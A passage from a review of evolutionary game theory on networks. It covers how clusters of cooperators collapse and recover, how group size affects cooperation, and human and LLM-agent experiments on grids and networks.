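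Each leaf belongs to a two-member group with the hub and to the large group centred on the hub. When the hub's site becomes empty, the leaves compete for it. They all receive the same share from the large group, so a cooperating leaf earns more than a defecting one only if the r/2 it gets back from its own contribution to the small group exceeds the two units it contributes in total, which requires r > 4.

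Wang and Su call stars particularly good for cooperation. On a large star, however, the threshold of 4 is also roughly the value of r above which a leaf gains by contributing, so there is hardly a dilemma left. The small groups make this possible only because they have the same r as the large one. The result for two large stars joined at their hubs is more impressive, because with averaged payoffs and death-birth updating the threshold falls to 1.82, even though leaves still lose by contributing until r is about 4.

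The same caution applies to their survey of all 12,111 connected networks with three to eight players. Under each of three update rules, over 98% of the networks favoured cooperation at some r of 30 or less, and only the fully connected networks did not favour it at any r. But groups in these networks have at most eight members, so contributing is in a player's own interest at values of r well below 30. In a real network of alliances among 16 tribes in New Guinea, the threshold r was at least 13, which is above the average group size of about eight.

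### Clusters in a hidden geometry

In a scale-free network, a few players, called hubs, have very many neighbours. Hubs link distant parts of the network, which makes it hard to see what a compact cluster would look like. To look for clusters, Kleineberg (2017), in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, placed each player on a disc. Hubs are near the centre, and players at similar angles are more likely to be linked. A cluster of cooperators occupies a slice of the disc.

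Kleineberg simulated the prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.2 and S = −0.2 under the Fermi rule, starting with cooperators at random positions. Cooperation fell at first as the remaining cooperators concentrated in a few slices, then rose as it spread from those slices. The pattern on grids is much the same.

A slice of the disc protects its members because it has few ties to the outside. In a small example where a quarter of the players cooperated, the cooperators had 53 ties to defectors when they occupied a single slice and 125 when they formed a connected group scattered around the disc. Ties to other cooperators are therefore not enough to protect a player who also has many ties to defectors.

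To compare clusters with hubs, Kleineberg always started with half the players cooperating, but placed the cooperators at random, mostly on hubs, or in one slice. On a map of internet connections, which has very large hubs, cooperation lasted under the widest range of payoffs when it started on the hubs. On a network of scientific co-authors, where the number of ties per person varies less and there are many more triangles, cooperation lasted under a wider range when it started in a slice. Large hubs harm clusters that start in a slice because the hubs' many long-distance ties expose cooperators to defectors.

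At the harsher payoffs of T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, cooperators starting at random positions nearly disappeared. A slice of cooperators could survive if it had more than about 1,000 players, triangles were common and the network was not too uneven. In large networks of this kind, the slice barely spread, and the final share of cooperators was close to the initial 50%.

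## 2007 to 2026: Measuring the collapse and the recovery

A survival threshold does not measure how far cooperation first falls or how long it then takes to recover. In *Insight into the so-called spatial reciprocity*, Wang, Kokubo and colleagues (2013) followed the prisoner's dilemma over time under different update rules and divided a typical run into two periods. Cooperation falls in the enduring period, as defectors exploit scattered cooperators, then rises in the expanding period, as the surviving clusters convert the defectors around them.

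Some runs have only one of these periods. If no cooperators survive the enduring period, the expanding period never begins. In *Effect of Initial Fraction of Cooperators on Cooperative Behavior*, Shigaki, Wang and colleagues (2013) note that cooperation can also rise from the first round if the dilemma is weak and few players cooperate at the start.

### Why cooperation falls before it rises

Suppose players have eight neighbours and copy the highest scorer, b is 1.4, and a random half of them start as cooperators. The average player has four cooperating neighbours, which gives a cooperator 4 and a defector 5.6. More than a third of the defectors have at least five cooperating neighbours and score 7 or more. A cooperator scores more than 7 only if all eight neighbours cooperate, and only one cooperator in 256 has eight cooperating neighbours. Most cooperators therefore have a defector as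 their highest-scoring neighbour and switch to defecting in the first round.

This collapse also leaves defectors with fewer cooperators to score from. A 3×3 block of cooperators can grow at this value of b, but a single stray cooperator nearby is enough to hold it back. A defector that faces the middle cooperator on one side of the block and also touches the stray scores 5.6 instead of 4.2, more than that cooperator's 5. But isolated strays defect in the next round, and once those near a block are gone, the block starts to grow.

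According to Wang and colleagues, the final level of cooperation depends on whether a "perfect" cluster has formed by the end of the enduring period, and on how it then expands. When copying involves no chance, the cluster's borders stay smooth and cooperators can take over, but random copying makes the borders rough, which helps defectors. A later review, *Influence of bolstering network reciprocity in the evolutionary spatial Prisoner's Dilemma game* (2018), compared many proposed ways to increase cooperation on the eight-neighbour grid under copy-the-best. It identified similar factors in the shape of the clusters at the end of the enduring period and how well a single perfect cluster (the smallest patch) can expand.

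### Starting with 15% or 85% cooperators

Shigaki and colleagues tested how the starting share of cooperators affects the two periods. Their main simulations had 10,000 players on a four-neighbour grid, who all updated at once and copied the best. The cost-to-benefit ratio was 0.2, and they averaged up to 100 runs for each setting.

They described the clusters with three measures:

- Cluster number is how many separate clusters there are.
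- Cluster size is how many cooperators a cluster contains.
- Cluster shape compares the links between a cluster's members with the links from its members to defectors, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is positive if more of the links are internal.

The averages for size and shape gave larger clusters more weight, so that isolated cooperators would not dominate them. On this grid, a 2×2 block has 4 internal links and 8 external ones, so its shape is negative. A 3×3 block has 12 of each, and a 4×4 block has 24 internal and 16 external links. A square therefore needs sides of at least four players to have a positive shape.

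Final cooperation was highest when only about 15% of players cooperated at the start. A few clusters survived the enduring period and then took over nearly the whole grid. The measures of cluster size and shape were also highest at this starting share, and the number of clusters was lowest. When 85% of players cooperated at the start, many more clusters survived, but many defectors also remained between them.

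The three measures changed as follows:

| Measure | 15% start, enduring | 15% start, expanding | 85% start, enduring | 85% start, expanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | falls | falls | rises | falls |
| Size | rises | rises | falls | rises |
| Shape | rises | rises | falls | rises |

When 15% of players start as cooperators, most cooperators are alone or in tiny groups. These disappear first, which leaves fewer but larger clusters. When 85% start as cooperators, nearly all of them belong to one huge cluster full of holes, which defectors break into pieces. Shigaki and colleagues suggest that cooperation does best when all three measures move in the same direction in both periods. They show this for only two starting shares at one cost, so it may not hold generally.

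Below 15%, cooperators died out in most runs, perhaps because the random starts contained too few seeds (clusters that can grow). On this grid, each member of a 2×2 block scores two benefits minus four costs, while a defector beside it scores one benefit. The block can therefore grow if the cost is less than a quarter of the benefit. A random start with 15% cooperators contains about five 2×2 blocks among 10,000 players. With 10% there is one on average, and roughly a third of runs have none. With 5%, more than nine runs in ten have none. These counts are approximate because other shapes can also grow and stray cooperators can destroy a block.

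Shigaki and colleagues attribute the weaker recovery from an 85% start to clusters interfering with each other. This can happen because a defector caught between clusters can outscore every cooperator next to it. With the benefit set to 1 and the cost to 0.2, a cooperator next to a defector scores at most 2.2. A defector that touches two cooperators scores 2, so it can still switch, and clusters with straight borders can close the last gap between them. But a defector in a notch between irregular clusters may touch three cooperators and score 3, so none of them can convert it. The more clusters there are, the more often they meet and leave such defectors behind.

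Jiménez, Lugo and colleagues had found a similar effect in the same game in *Emergence and resilience of cooperation in the spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (2007). They gave cooperators a fixed reward to divide among themselves, which let even a lone cooperator start a cluster. A larger reward let clusters grow larger. However, when the cost was low and many players cooperated at the start, increasing the reward sometimes reduced cooperation, because the larger clusters overlapped and formed rugged borders where defectors touching three cooperators could invade again. Still larger rewards overcame these defectors too.

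A high starting share of cooperators also means that many defectors start out isolated. Jiménez and colleagues found that when the cost is below a quarter of the benefit, a lone defector among cooperators converts its four neighbours and then stops, leaving a patch of five defectors. When 85% of players start as cooperators, about half of the initial defectors have only cooperating neighbours, so many of the defectors who remain at the end may come from such patches rather than from collisions between clusters. Shigaki and colleagues do not separate the two causes.

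Connected clusters do not always help cooperation. *Cooperation percolation in spatial evolutionary games* (2019) reports that in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game, a cluster spans the whole grid once the starting share of cooperators passes a threshold. Such a cluster can still contain many defectors.

The peak at a low starting share of cooperators may also be specific to regular grids and deterministic copying. Shigaki and colleagues found it only at cost-to-benefit ratios below 0.3, and most clearly on the four-neighbour grid. On networks with hubs, a higher starting share usually led to more cooperation, because cooperators were then more likely to occupy the hubs.

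### Survivors that are too small

In the seed experiments described earlier, with groups of five and r = 4, clusters on the square grid survived most reliably once they had nine members, while five were enough on the kagome lattice. Flores and colleagues built these seeds in layers around one cooperator, starting with the players who shared the most games with it. A defector in one of those positions is especially harmful because it shares games with many of the cluster's members and can exploit them all.

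Once that inner layer is complete, extra cooperators make little difference, because the cluster could have converted those players itself. A nine-player seed soon grows to ten players anyway. Seed size affected whether cooperation recovered, but the population reached the same final share of cooperators whenever a seed survived.

In *Performance appraisal promotes cooperation in spatial public goods games*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report a recovery that started and then failed. They divided only part of each pool equally and distributed the rest according to scores from neighbours. Cooperators got higher scores if the group around the neighbour scoring them was more cooperative, and defectors got negative scores. Scores also built up a player's reputation, and a good reputation made successful players more likely to be copied. The grid had 2,500 players, half of them cooperators at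 the start, and r was 3.

When the players divided 75% of the pool equally, cooperators had formed clusters by step 10. The clusters kept growing, and by step 1,000 only a few defectors survived inside them. When the players divided 95% equally, only a few small clusters remained at step 10. One of them had grown slightly by step 100, but by step 1,000 no cooperators were left.

Li and colleagues explain that the clusters in the second run were too small to have high-scoring cooperators in their interior, who could have supported those on the border. But cooperators also earned less in that run, because less of the pool depended on the scores. Isolating the effect of cluster size requires placing small and large clusters in the same game, as Flores and colleagues did.

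In the same study, when 90% of the pool was divided equally and reputation had a weaker effect, cooperation on the grid first fell and then recovered. On a small-world network, where a tenth of the links lead to random players, it fell and did not recover. When 80% was divided equally, cooperators survived on both networks.

### How long recovery takes

If the surviving clusters can grow, the recovery time is roughly the distance between them divided by the speed at which their borders approach each other. With eight neighbours, the copy-the-best rule and b below 3/2, a 3×3 block grows by one cell on every side each round.

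Suppose such blocks are spaced evenly, with their centres 30 cells apart. The gap between two blocks is 27 cells and shrinks by two cells per round, so they meet after about 14 rounds. If the centres are 15 cells apart, the gap is 12 cells and the blocks meet after 6. After t rounds, each block has (2t + 3)² members, which gives these shares of cooperators:

| Round | Blocks 30 cells apart | Blocks 15 cells apart |
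|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% |
| 3 | 9% | 36% |
| 6 | 25% | 100% |
| 10 | 59% | – |
| 13 | 93% | – |

Cooperation rises slowly at first and then faster, because a larger block has a longer border. With four times as many survivors, the distance between them is halved, so recovery takes roughly half as long. When survivors are scattered at random, the widest gaps take longest to close, so the last part of the recovery is slower than in the table.

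Blocks of cooperators merge if the gap between them is an even number of columns wide, but not if it is odd. If two columns of defectors are left, each defector touches three cooperators and scores 3b, less than the 5 of a border cooperator, so both columns switch to cooperating at once. If one column is left, each defector touches three cooperators on each side and scores 6b, so it keeps defecting.

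When b is below 4/3, this single column does not change, because 6b is less than the 8 scored by cooperators one row behind the border. Above 4/3, the border cooperators copy the defectors and the column becomes three cells wide, but its outer cells switch back in the next round. This explains the motionless and alternating lines of defectors in Nowak's simulations. The blocks 30 cells apart would therefore stop growing when they covered 93% of the cells, with a grid of defectors between them.

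The number of neighbours affects how quickly a cluster gains members. In Jiménez and colleagues' model with four neighbours, a cluster that starts from one cooperator grows into a diamond and has 2t² + 2t + 1 members after t rounds. After ten rounds, it has 221 members, while the cluster that starts as a 3×3 block with eight neighbours has 529. The tips of the diamond and the sides of the square advance equally fast, but the diamond does not grow diagonally. Jiménez and colleagues report that their simulations on a 100 × 100 grid generally settled after about 100 rounds.

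This calculation gives another reason to doubt that slow growth explains Segovia-Martin's results near b = 5/3. A single block that gained one row per round on each side would cover his grid in about 50 rounds, but at b = 1.66 he still counted about 65 changing clusters per run after about 100 rounds.

The last stage of recovery can be slow even when cooperators are certain to win. Takiguchi and Nemoto estimated how long the last defectors take to disappear from a public goods game without noise when r exceeds the group size. If the remaining clusters of defectors disappear only by wandering into each other and merging, going from 50 clusters to 25 takes twice as long as going from 100 to 50. A population may therefore reach 90% cooperation quickly but take much longer to reach 100%.

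### Whether smaller groups recover faster

Group size could change the recovery time by affecting how many clusters survive, how large a cluster must be to grow, and how fast its border moves. No published study appears to have plotted recovery over time in populations of imitating players that differ in group size but have the same r, so most of the answer has to come from calculations and from studies of final levels of cooperation.

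The scores of small blocks show how group size affects the seed. Suppose players copy the best and add up their payoffs from all their groups. With four neighbours and groups of five, the groups of a cooperator in the middle of a side of a 3×3 block have 16 contributors in total, and those of the defector facing it have 7. The defector switches if the cooperator's extra income, 9r/5, is greater than the 5 units it contributes, so r must be above 2.78. With eight neighbours and groups of nine, the totals are 42 and 21 and the cooperator contributes 9 units, so r must be above 3.86. The same method gives the other conditions:

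| Block | Groups of five | r/G | Groups of nine | r/G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 grows | r above 4.17 | 0.83 | r above 8.10 | 0.90 |
| 3×3 survives intact | r above 2.27 | 0.45 | r above 2.89 | 0.32 |
| 3×3 grows | r above 2.78 | 0.56 | r above 3.86 | 0.43 |

At the same r, clusters always do at least as well in the smaller groups as in the larger ones. When r = 3, a 3×3 block grows if groups have five members but only keeps its size if they have nine. When r/G is 0.5 for both group sizes, the block instead grows only in the larger groups. The 2×2 block is an exception, since it does better in smaller groups whether r or r/G is held equal.

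Smaller groups also allow smaller blocks of cooperators to grow, and a random start contains more of these blocks. At r = 4.6, a 2×2 block can grow with groups of five but not with groups of nine. If half of 10,000 players start as cooperators at random, there are about 625 complete 2×2 blocks and only about 20 complete 3×3 blocks. Many of these will not survive the first rounds, and some of the 2×2 blocks overlap, but smaller groups should still leave more surviving blocks, closer together.

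The early collapse should also be milder in smaller groups. At the start, cooperators are scattered at random, so payoffs are close to those in a well-mixed population, where cooperation declines in proportion to 1 − r/G. At r = 4.6, that quantity is 0.08 for groups of five and 0.49 for groups of nine.

However, borders move no faster with smaller groups in this model. At r = 4.6, the sides of a 3×3 block advance one row per round with either group size. With eight neighbours the block also grows diagonally, so after ten rounds it has 529 members, compared with 309 with four neighbours. For the same number of seeds, the population with larger groups would recover sooner. Smaller groups recover faster at this r only if they have enough extra survivors to make up for each cluster's slower growth.

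Random copying makes border speed harder to predict. A defector on a straight border has one cooperator among its four neighbours with groups of five, and three among its eight with groups of nine, so it is more likely to pick a cooperator to copy with the larger groups. But the new cooperator then earns less than the defectors beside it, by 2.6 with groups of five and 7.7 with groups of nine when r = 4. With larger groups, cooperators may therefore advance more often but also lose more of those advances, and only simulations can show which effect is stronger.

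Flores and colleagues' simulations of different grids show that smaller groups can also prevent growth. In their version with almost no noise, players counted only the group centred on them. On a honeycomb grid, where groups have four members, clusters neither grew nor shrank when r/G was between 0.5 and 1. Cooperation fell until only clusters from the random start remained, and there was no expanding period. On some grids with larger groups, clusters grew in the same range of r/G, although defectors kept invading them. Applied to a single value of r, their results give the following outcomes at r = 3.9:

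| Grid | G | r/G | Clusters of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | 4 | 0.98 | survive without growing |
| Square, four neighbours | 5 | 0.78 | die out |
| Kagome | 5 | 0.78 | grow, but defectors survive |
| Triangular | 7 | 0.56 | grow, but defectors survive |
| Square, eight neighbours | 9 | 0.43 | die out |

Here, the smallest groups protect their initial clusters but never recover what they lose, while groups of seven do. But the two grids with groups of five have opposite outcomes, which shows that the grids differ in more than group size. The pattern also may not hold when players count all their groups.

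Researchers can compare group sizes without a grid by using a hypergraph, a network in which each link, called a hyperedge, is a group and can join more than two players. In *Cooperation in Public Goods Games over Uniform Random Hypergraphs with Game Transitions*, Wei, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared group sizes from two to five, with 1,000 players placed in groups at random. Each player compared its payoff with that of the highest earner in one of its groups, and was more likely to copy that player if the difference was larger.

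In this model, r could switch between a higher and a lower value depending on how many group members cooperated, but Wei and colleagues also tested a fixed r. Cooperation then barely survived at r = 2.5 in groups of three (r/G of about 0.83) and at r = 3.1 in groups of four (about 0.77). Smaller groups again needed a lower r but a higher return per unit contributed. *Evolutionary dynamics of higher-order interactions in social networks* (2020) had also found that the required r/G falls as groups get larger.

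Wei and colleagues ran each simulation for 10,000 steps and reported averages over the last 4,000. These averages do not show how quickly cooperation recovered. At every group size, players belonged to about seven groups on average, so players in larger groups also had more co-players.

Speed is easier to calculate in a well-mixed population, where cooperation can grow only if r is above G. In the replicator equation, the time cooperation takes to spread is inversely proportional to r/G − 1. At r = 6, groups of three would go from 10% to 90% cooperators five times as fast as groups of five, but if r/G were the same for both, they would take equally long. *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020), a review of research on hypergraphs, describes models in which r depends on group size. In these models, choosing a suitable hypergraph can set the threshold for cooperation and the time a population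 takes to settle independently of each other, so a low threshold need not mean a fast recovery.

The published curves closest to a direct test don't settle how group size affects the speed of recovery. Szolnoki and Perc plotted cooperation over time for groups of 5 and 445, but at different values of r/G and from a prepared starting pattern, and cooperation eventually died out at both sizes. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki found the fastest recovery in the smallest groups at a single r, but their model put groups of all sizes in one population, so players could copy strategies that had succeeded in groups of other sizes. A direct test would use a separate population for each group size, with the same r, number of neighbours and starting share of cooperators, and measure how long each takes to regain the cooperation it lost.

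## 2010 to 2026: Experiments with people and language models

In simulations, cooperation collapses and then recovers because players copy neighbours who do well. People can use any rule they like, so researchers have put them on virtual grids and networks to see whether the same thing happens. In most of these experiments, cooperation fell and did not recover.

### Grids and large networks

Arne Traulsen and colleagues published an early test on a two-dimensional grid in 2010. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) describe the set-up and reanalyse the data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*. Groups of 16 people played a prisoner's dilemma for 25 rounds on a 4 × 4 grid whose edges wrapped around, so each player had four neighbours. Players kept the same neighbours in 15 groups and moved to random positions after every round in the other ten. Cooperation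 declined in both sets of groups, with no significant difference between them.

In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) placed 169 students on a 13 × 13 grid, each with eight neighbours. Two neighbours who both cooperated received 7 cents each, a defector received 10 cents from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. On Nowak and May's scale, the defector's payoff b is 10/7, or about 1.43, which is low enough for even a 2×2 block of cooperators to grow if players copy the highest scorer. When the researchers simulated that rule on a grid of the same size, cooperation ended up either at zero or close to 100%, depending on the starting pattern.

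With fixed neighbours, more than half of the students cooperated at first, but cooperation fell to around 20% over about 25 rounds and stayed there. The same students then played 60 rounds with new random neighbours each time, and cooperation remained at about 20%. When they went back to fixed neighbours, cooperation started at 32% and fell again.

Grujić and colleagues also looked for clusters directly. In the first part, only three students cooperated always or nearly always, and none of them were neighbours. In the last part, nine did. On average, 1.33 of each one's eight neighbours were also such cooperators, compared with 0.39 when the researchers shuffled everyone's position at random. This suggests some clustering, but nine people are too few to settle the question.

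*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) describes a much larger experiment with a similar outcome. It involved 1,229 students from 42 Spanish high schools. Of these, 625 played on a 25 × 25 grid with four neighbours each, and the other 604 played on an uneven network with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. The payoffs had the same proportions as in the 2010 study. On both networks, cooperation started at about 60%, dropped quickly to 40% and then drifted down to about 30% over 51 rounds. The two curves were nearly identical, although hubs (players with many neighbours) had helped cooperators in many simulations.

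The same students then played 59 rounds with changing neighbours. Cooperation started at the low level it had fallen to over the previous 51 rounds, so the students' experience of that decline may explain the low start just as well as the reshuffling does.

### What people respond to

Copying the best earner explains these choices poorly. In both 2010 experiments, people's choices matched the last choice of their highest-scoring neighbour more than 70% of the time. In Traulsen's experiment, however, that neighbour was nearly always a defector, so anyone who defected seemed to be copying. To find out how much apparent copying would occur by chance, the researchers shuffled the players' positions but kept each player's sequence of choices. In the 13 × 13 experiment, the real data contained no more copying than the shuffled data. In Traulsen's data, Grujić and colleagues found slightly more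 copying than in the shuffled data.

Most people responded to what their neighbours had done, in a pattern Grujić and colleagues call "moody conditional cooperation". People who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had cooperated. People who had just defected were unlikely to cooperate, and slightly less likely if many of their neighbours had cooperated. In the first part of the experiment, 125 of the 169 students behaved conditionally, while 41 always or mostly defected.

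Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern on both of their networks. The students could see their neighbours' payoffs, but differences in payoff did not predict their next choice. In Traulsen's experiment, however, players were more likely to switch strategy when someone using the other strategy had earned much more.

Conditional cooperation of this kind makes it hard for clusters to survive or grow. A cooperator at the corner of a 3×3 block has three cooperating neighbours out of eight. Under copy-the-best, it keeps cooperating because one of those neighbours, the centre, has a high score. In the last part of the 13 × 13 experiment, people in this position kept cooperating only a little more than half the time. If each corner keeps cooperating with probability 0.55, all four do so in a given round only about 9% of the time. Defectors beside the block are unlikely to make up for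 these losses by starting to cooperate, because seeing more cooperators does not make them more willing to do so.

People also switched strategy when all their neighbours were using the same one as they were, which was common in Traulsen's experiment, especially in the early rounds. Grujić and colleagues fitted three update rules to the data: copy-the-best and a version of the Fermi rule, both with random switching added, and moody conditional cooperation. When they simulated these rules, a fixed grid did not increase cooperation under any of them, even with far more players than in the experiment.

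*Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (2016) offers an explanation in which people learn from their own results. They tend to repeat an action if it earned more than they had hoped for, and to change it otherwise. In this model too, the structure of the population makes little difference.

### When cooperation lasts

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argue that most earlier experiments used payoffs that were too harsh for a network to help. They start from the rule that the benefit-to-cost ratio must exceed the number of neighbours, which Ohtsuki and colleagues had derived for simulated players. Traulsen's experiment had a ratio of 3 and four neighbours. For games without a separate benefit and cost, the equivalent ratio is

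(T + R − S − P) / (T + P − R − S).

In the donation game, this ratio reduces to b/c. With the payoffs of 10, 7, 0 and 0 in the 13 × 13 experiment, it is 17/3, or about 5.67, which is too low for eight neighbours.

Rand and colleagues tested the rule by arranging people on a ring with one, two or three neighbours on each side. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points. In a laboratory experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds in sessions of about eight people. Each player had two neighbours, and the benefit-to-cost ratio was 6. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed, but declined when players changed places every round.

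They then ran 15-round games online with 1,163 people, in sessions of about 24, and tested all nine combinations of ratio and number of neighbours. When the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game. When the ratio was equal to or lower than the number of neighbours, cooperation kept falling, and an equal ratio did no better than a lower one. Reshuffling the players made cooperation decline even when the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours.

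Rand and colleagues measured clustering as the share of cooperators among cooperators' neighbours minus the share among defectors' neighbours. This difference rose within a few rounds when the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperation exceeded the number of neighbours, and stayed near zero when it did not. Where clusters formed, defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

The online results also fit the rule's prediction that people with fewer neighbours need a lower ratio, because meeting the condition still had an effect after the researchers controlled for the ratio. However, two of the three successful combinations had only two neighbours, and people with so few neighbours can easily reward or punish a particular one by changing their own choice.

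The rule could also have succeeded without people copying successful neighbours. Rand and colleagues point out that when the ratio exceeds the number of neighbours, a cooperator needs only one cooperating neighbour to make a profit. With four neighbours and a ratio of 6, cooperating costs 40 points and one cooperating neighbour provides 60. With six neighbours, cooperating costs 60 points, so one cooperating neighbour only covers the cost. People who cooperate as long as they make a profit could therefore produce the same threshold without comparing themselves with anyone.

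Under the rule, cooperation should have lasted on the 25 × 25 grid, which had a ratio of 5.67 and four neighbours, but it did not. Rand and colleagues object that the researchers ran the experiment only once on each network, and that high-school students may have experimented more with their choices. Random defections break up clusters, so the more common these defections are, the higher the ratio must be. In the online games that met the condition, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated still defected 5.1% of the time. Rand and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, the ratio must exceed 4.99 with four neighbours. The grid's 5.67 is not far above this, so slightly more random defection among the students could have cancelled the benefit of fixed neighbours.

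In the online games that did not meet the condition, the corresponding rate was 14.1%. People may defect at random less often when they can see that cooperation benefits them, so the low rate may be both a cause and a result of successful cooperation.

Cooperation can also last if people can choose their neighbours. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation stayed high when players could change their links often. These players tended to drop defectors and form links with cooperators. Cooperation failed when players could change links only rarely.

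### Larger and smaller groups

Several experiments on group size have used one-shot games, in which each participant makes a single decision in a group of strangers. These games have no grid or network, so participants have no neighbours to copy. The experiments therefore test how people respond to incentives, but cannot show whether clusters of cooperators survive.

Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, ran two online experiments, each holding a different incentive fixed. In a public goods game, each person had 10 cents and could contribute any amount of it. The return per unit contributed, r/G, was always 0.5, so r was 2 in groups of four and 20 in groups of 40. People contributed an average of 3.9 cents in the small groups and 6.9 cents in the large ones. The share who gave nothing fell from 48% to 21%.

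The other experiment was a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gave up 10 cents to provide 30 cents, shared equally among the other players. With two players, the other person received all 30 cents, but with eleven, each of the ten others received 3 cents. The total benefit didn't depend on group size, much as when r is fixed. In pairs, 41% of people cooperated, compared with 26% in groups of eleven.

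Barcelo and Capraro infer that the "pure" effect of a larger group is negative, and that large groups cooperate more only if the benefit of cooperating grows with group size. But both comparisons change incentives as well as group size. In one, the total benefit grows with the group. In the other, the total stays fixed, so each of the other players gets less in a larger group.

As in the public goods experiment, larger groups did better at the same r/G in Szolnoki and Perc's simulations, but probably for different reasons. In the simulations, larger groups help cooperators at the borders of clusters. The experiment had no borders, but a contribution of 10 cents produced $2 in total in a group of 40, compared with 20 cents in a group of four. People who care about others have more reason to contribute when the group gains more from it.

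Other researchers have not found such clear effects. Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, assigned 820 people to public goods games in groups of 4, 20 or 40. For the two larger sizes, they kept either r or r/G at the value it had in the groups of four. The average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were:

| Group size | r fixed at 1.6 | r/G fixed at 0.4 |
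|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| 20 | 11.0 | 14.1 |
| 40 | 12.7 | 13.2 |

Only the groups of 20 with a fixed r differed significantly from the groups of 4, and their members also expected others to contribute less. With r fixed, the return per token falls from 0.4 in a group of 4 to 0.04 in a group of 40, yet people still contributed nearly two-thirds of their tokens.

In a second experiment with 1,132 people and r fixed at 1.6, Wu and colleagues again report less cooperation in groups of 20 (69%) than in groups of four (77%). These figures include games in which others could punish defectors or choose partners by reputation. In the anonymous games, which are closest to their first experiment, they detected no difference between the two sizes with their statistical model.

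### Medium-sized groups

Some public goods stop growing once enough people have contributed. In *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, Capraro and Barcelo (2015) tested a game of this kind with 1,195 people and twelve group sizes from 3 to 100. Each cooperator gave up 10 cents and added 5 cents to everyone's payoff, but cooperators after the tenth added nothing. In the fitted lines, cooperation rose by about 1.9 percentage points per additional member up to 15 members, then fell by about 0.2 points per additional member.

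The peak at a group size of 15 is uncertain. Capraro and Barcelo split their data at 15 because cooperation was highest there, which makes a rise and fall easier to find. Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019), in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, suggest that the result at 15 may have been an outlier, and that the real peak could be broader and closer to 25.

They repeated the game with the same people in groups of 5 to 40, and set the limit at either 10 or 20 useful cooperators. Cooperation increased with group size, with no peak at intermediate sizes, and the limit made no difference. They estimated that the odds of a person cooperating were about 1.8 times as high in groups of 40 as in groups of 5. About half of the participants defected every time, and almost a tenth cooperated every time.

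But every participant played in the groups of 40 first and the groups of five last, over eight sessions two weeks apart. If people became less cooperative over time for any other reason, the decline would look like an effect of group size. Pereda and colleagues gave no feedback between sessions, so people could not have reacted to others' choices, but they may still have lost interest. Of the 200 people recruited, 107 completed the experiment. Those who dropped out had cooperated about as often as those who stayed, so dropouts probably do not explain the result.

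| Experiment | Group sizes | Held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelo and Capraro, public goods game | 4 and 40 | r/G | more cooperation in groups of 40 |
| Barcelo and Capraro, prisoner's dilemma | 2 and 11 | total benefit | less cooperation in groups of 11 |
| Wu and colleagues, first experiment | 4, 20 and 40 | r | less in groups of 20 than of 4, no clear difference between 4 and 40 |
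| Wu and colleagues, first experiment | 4, 20 and 40 | r/G | no clear difference |
| Capraro and Barcelo | 3 to 100 | r/G, up to ten cooperators | most cooperation in groups of 15 |
| Pereda and colleagues | 5 to 40 | r/G, up to 10 or 20 cooperators | more cooperation in larger groups |

Games with repeated rounds give mixed results too. Barcelo and Capraro cite an analysis of 27 public goods experiments that found a moderate positive effect of group size. They also cite a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a fixed benefit and cost. In that game, pairs cooperated more than groups of three, but groups of three, four and five hardly differed.

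### Language models in place of people

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (June 2026), Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues repeated the high-school experiment with language models as the players, using the same networks and payoffs. In each round, each model received a description of its neighbours' last choices and payoffs, then chose "green" to cooperate or "brown" to defect.

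The researchers first tried nine openly available models on the grid, and average cooperation varied widely among them. They used Llama 4, a 2025 model from Meta, for most of the study because its results were closest to the students'. This selection partly explains why it matches the students on the grid.

As with the students, cooperation among the Llama 4 players dropped early and then levelled off, and the curves for the grid and the uneven network largely overlapped. Average cooperation was 8 to 9 percentage points lower than among the students. The table also shows the standard deviation, which measures how much players differed in how often they cooperated.

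| Network | Players | Average cooperation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Students | 37% | 17 points |
| Grid | Llama 4 | 29% | 7 points |
| Uneven network | Students | 41% | 16 points |
| Uneven network | Llama 4 | 31% | 15 points |

On the grid, cooperation rates varied much less among the Llama 4 players than among the students, some of whom cooperated nearly all the time and others almost never. The standard deviation among the Llama 4 players was 7 percentage points. Chance alone would have produced about 6 points if every player had cooperated with a probability of 29% in each of 51 rounds, so any lasting differences between them were small. On the uneven network, the Llama 4 players varied about as much as the students. When neighbours changed every round, they varied much less than the students on both networks.

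The models also responded to their neighbours differently from the students. On the grid, after a player cooperated, Llama 4's probability of cooperating again differed from the students' by an average of 39 percentage points across different shares of cooperating neighbours. After a player defected, Llama 4's probability of cooperating changed in the opposite direction from the students' as more neighbours cooperated.

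Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then replaced a fifth of the players with ones that chose at random, because some of the students may have played that way. This brought the round-to-round fluctuations on both fixed networks closer to the students'. On the grid, it also reduced the average difference after cooperating from 39 to 25 points.

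## 2021 to 2026: Mixed group sizes, group-level copying and learning agents

Most of the results so far assume uniform rules. Researchers have relaxed these rules by using hypergraphs, in which each link is a group. One player can then belong to a pair, a group of three and a group of five at the same time, and each group size can have its own multiplication factor. Researchers have also replaced the rule that players copy successful individuals.

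### Groups on a hypergraph

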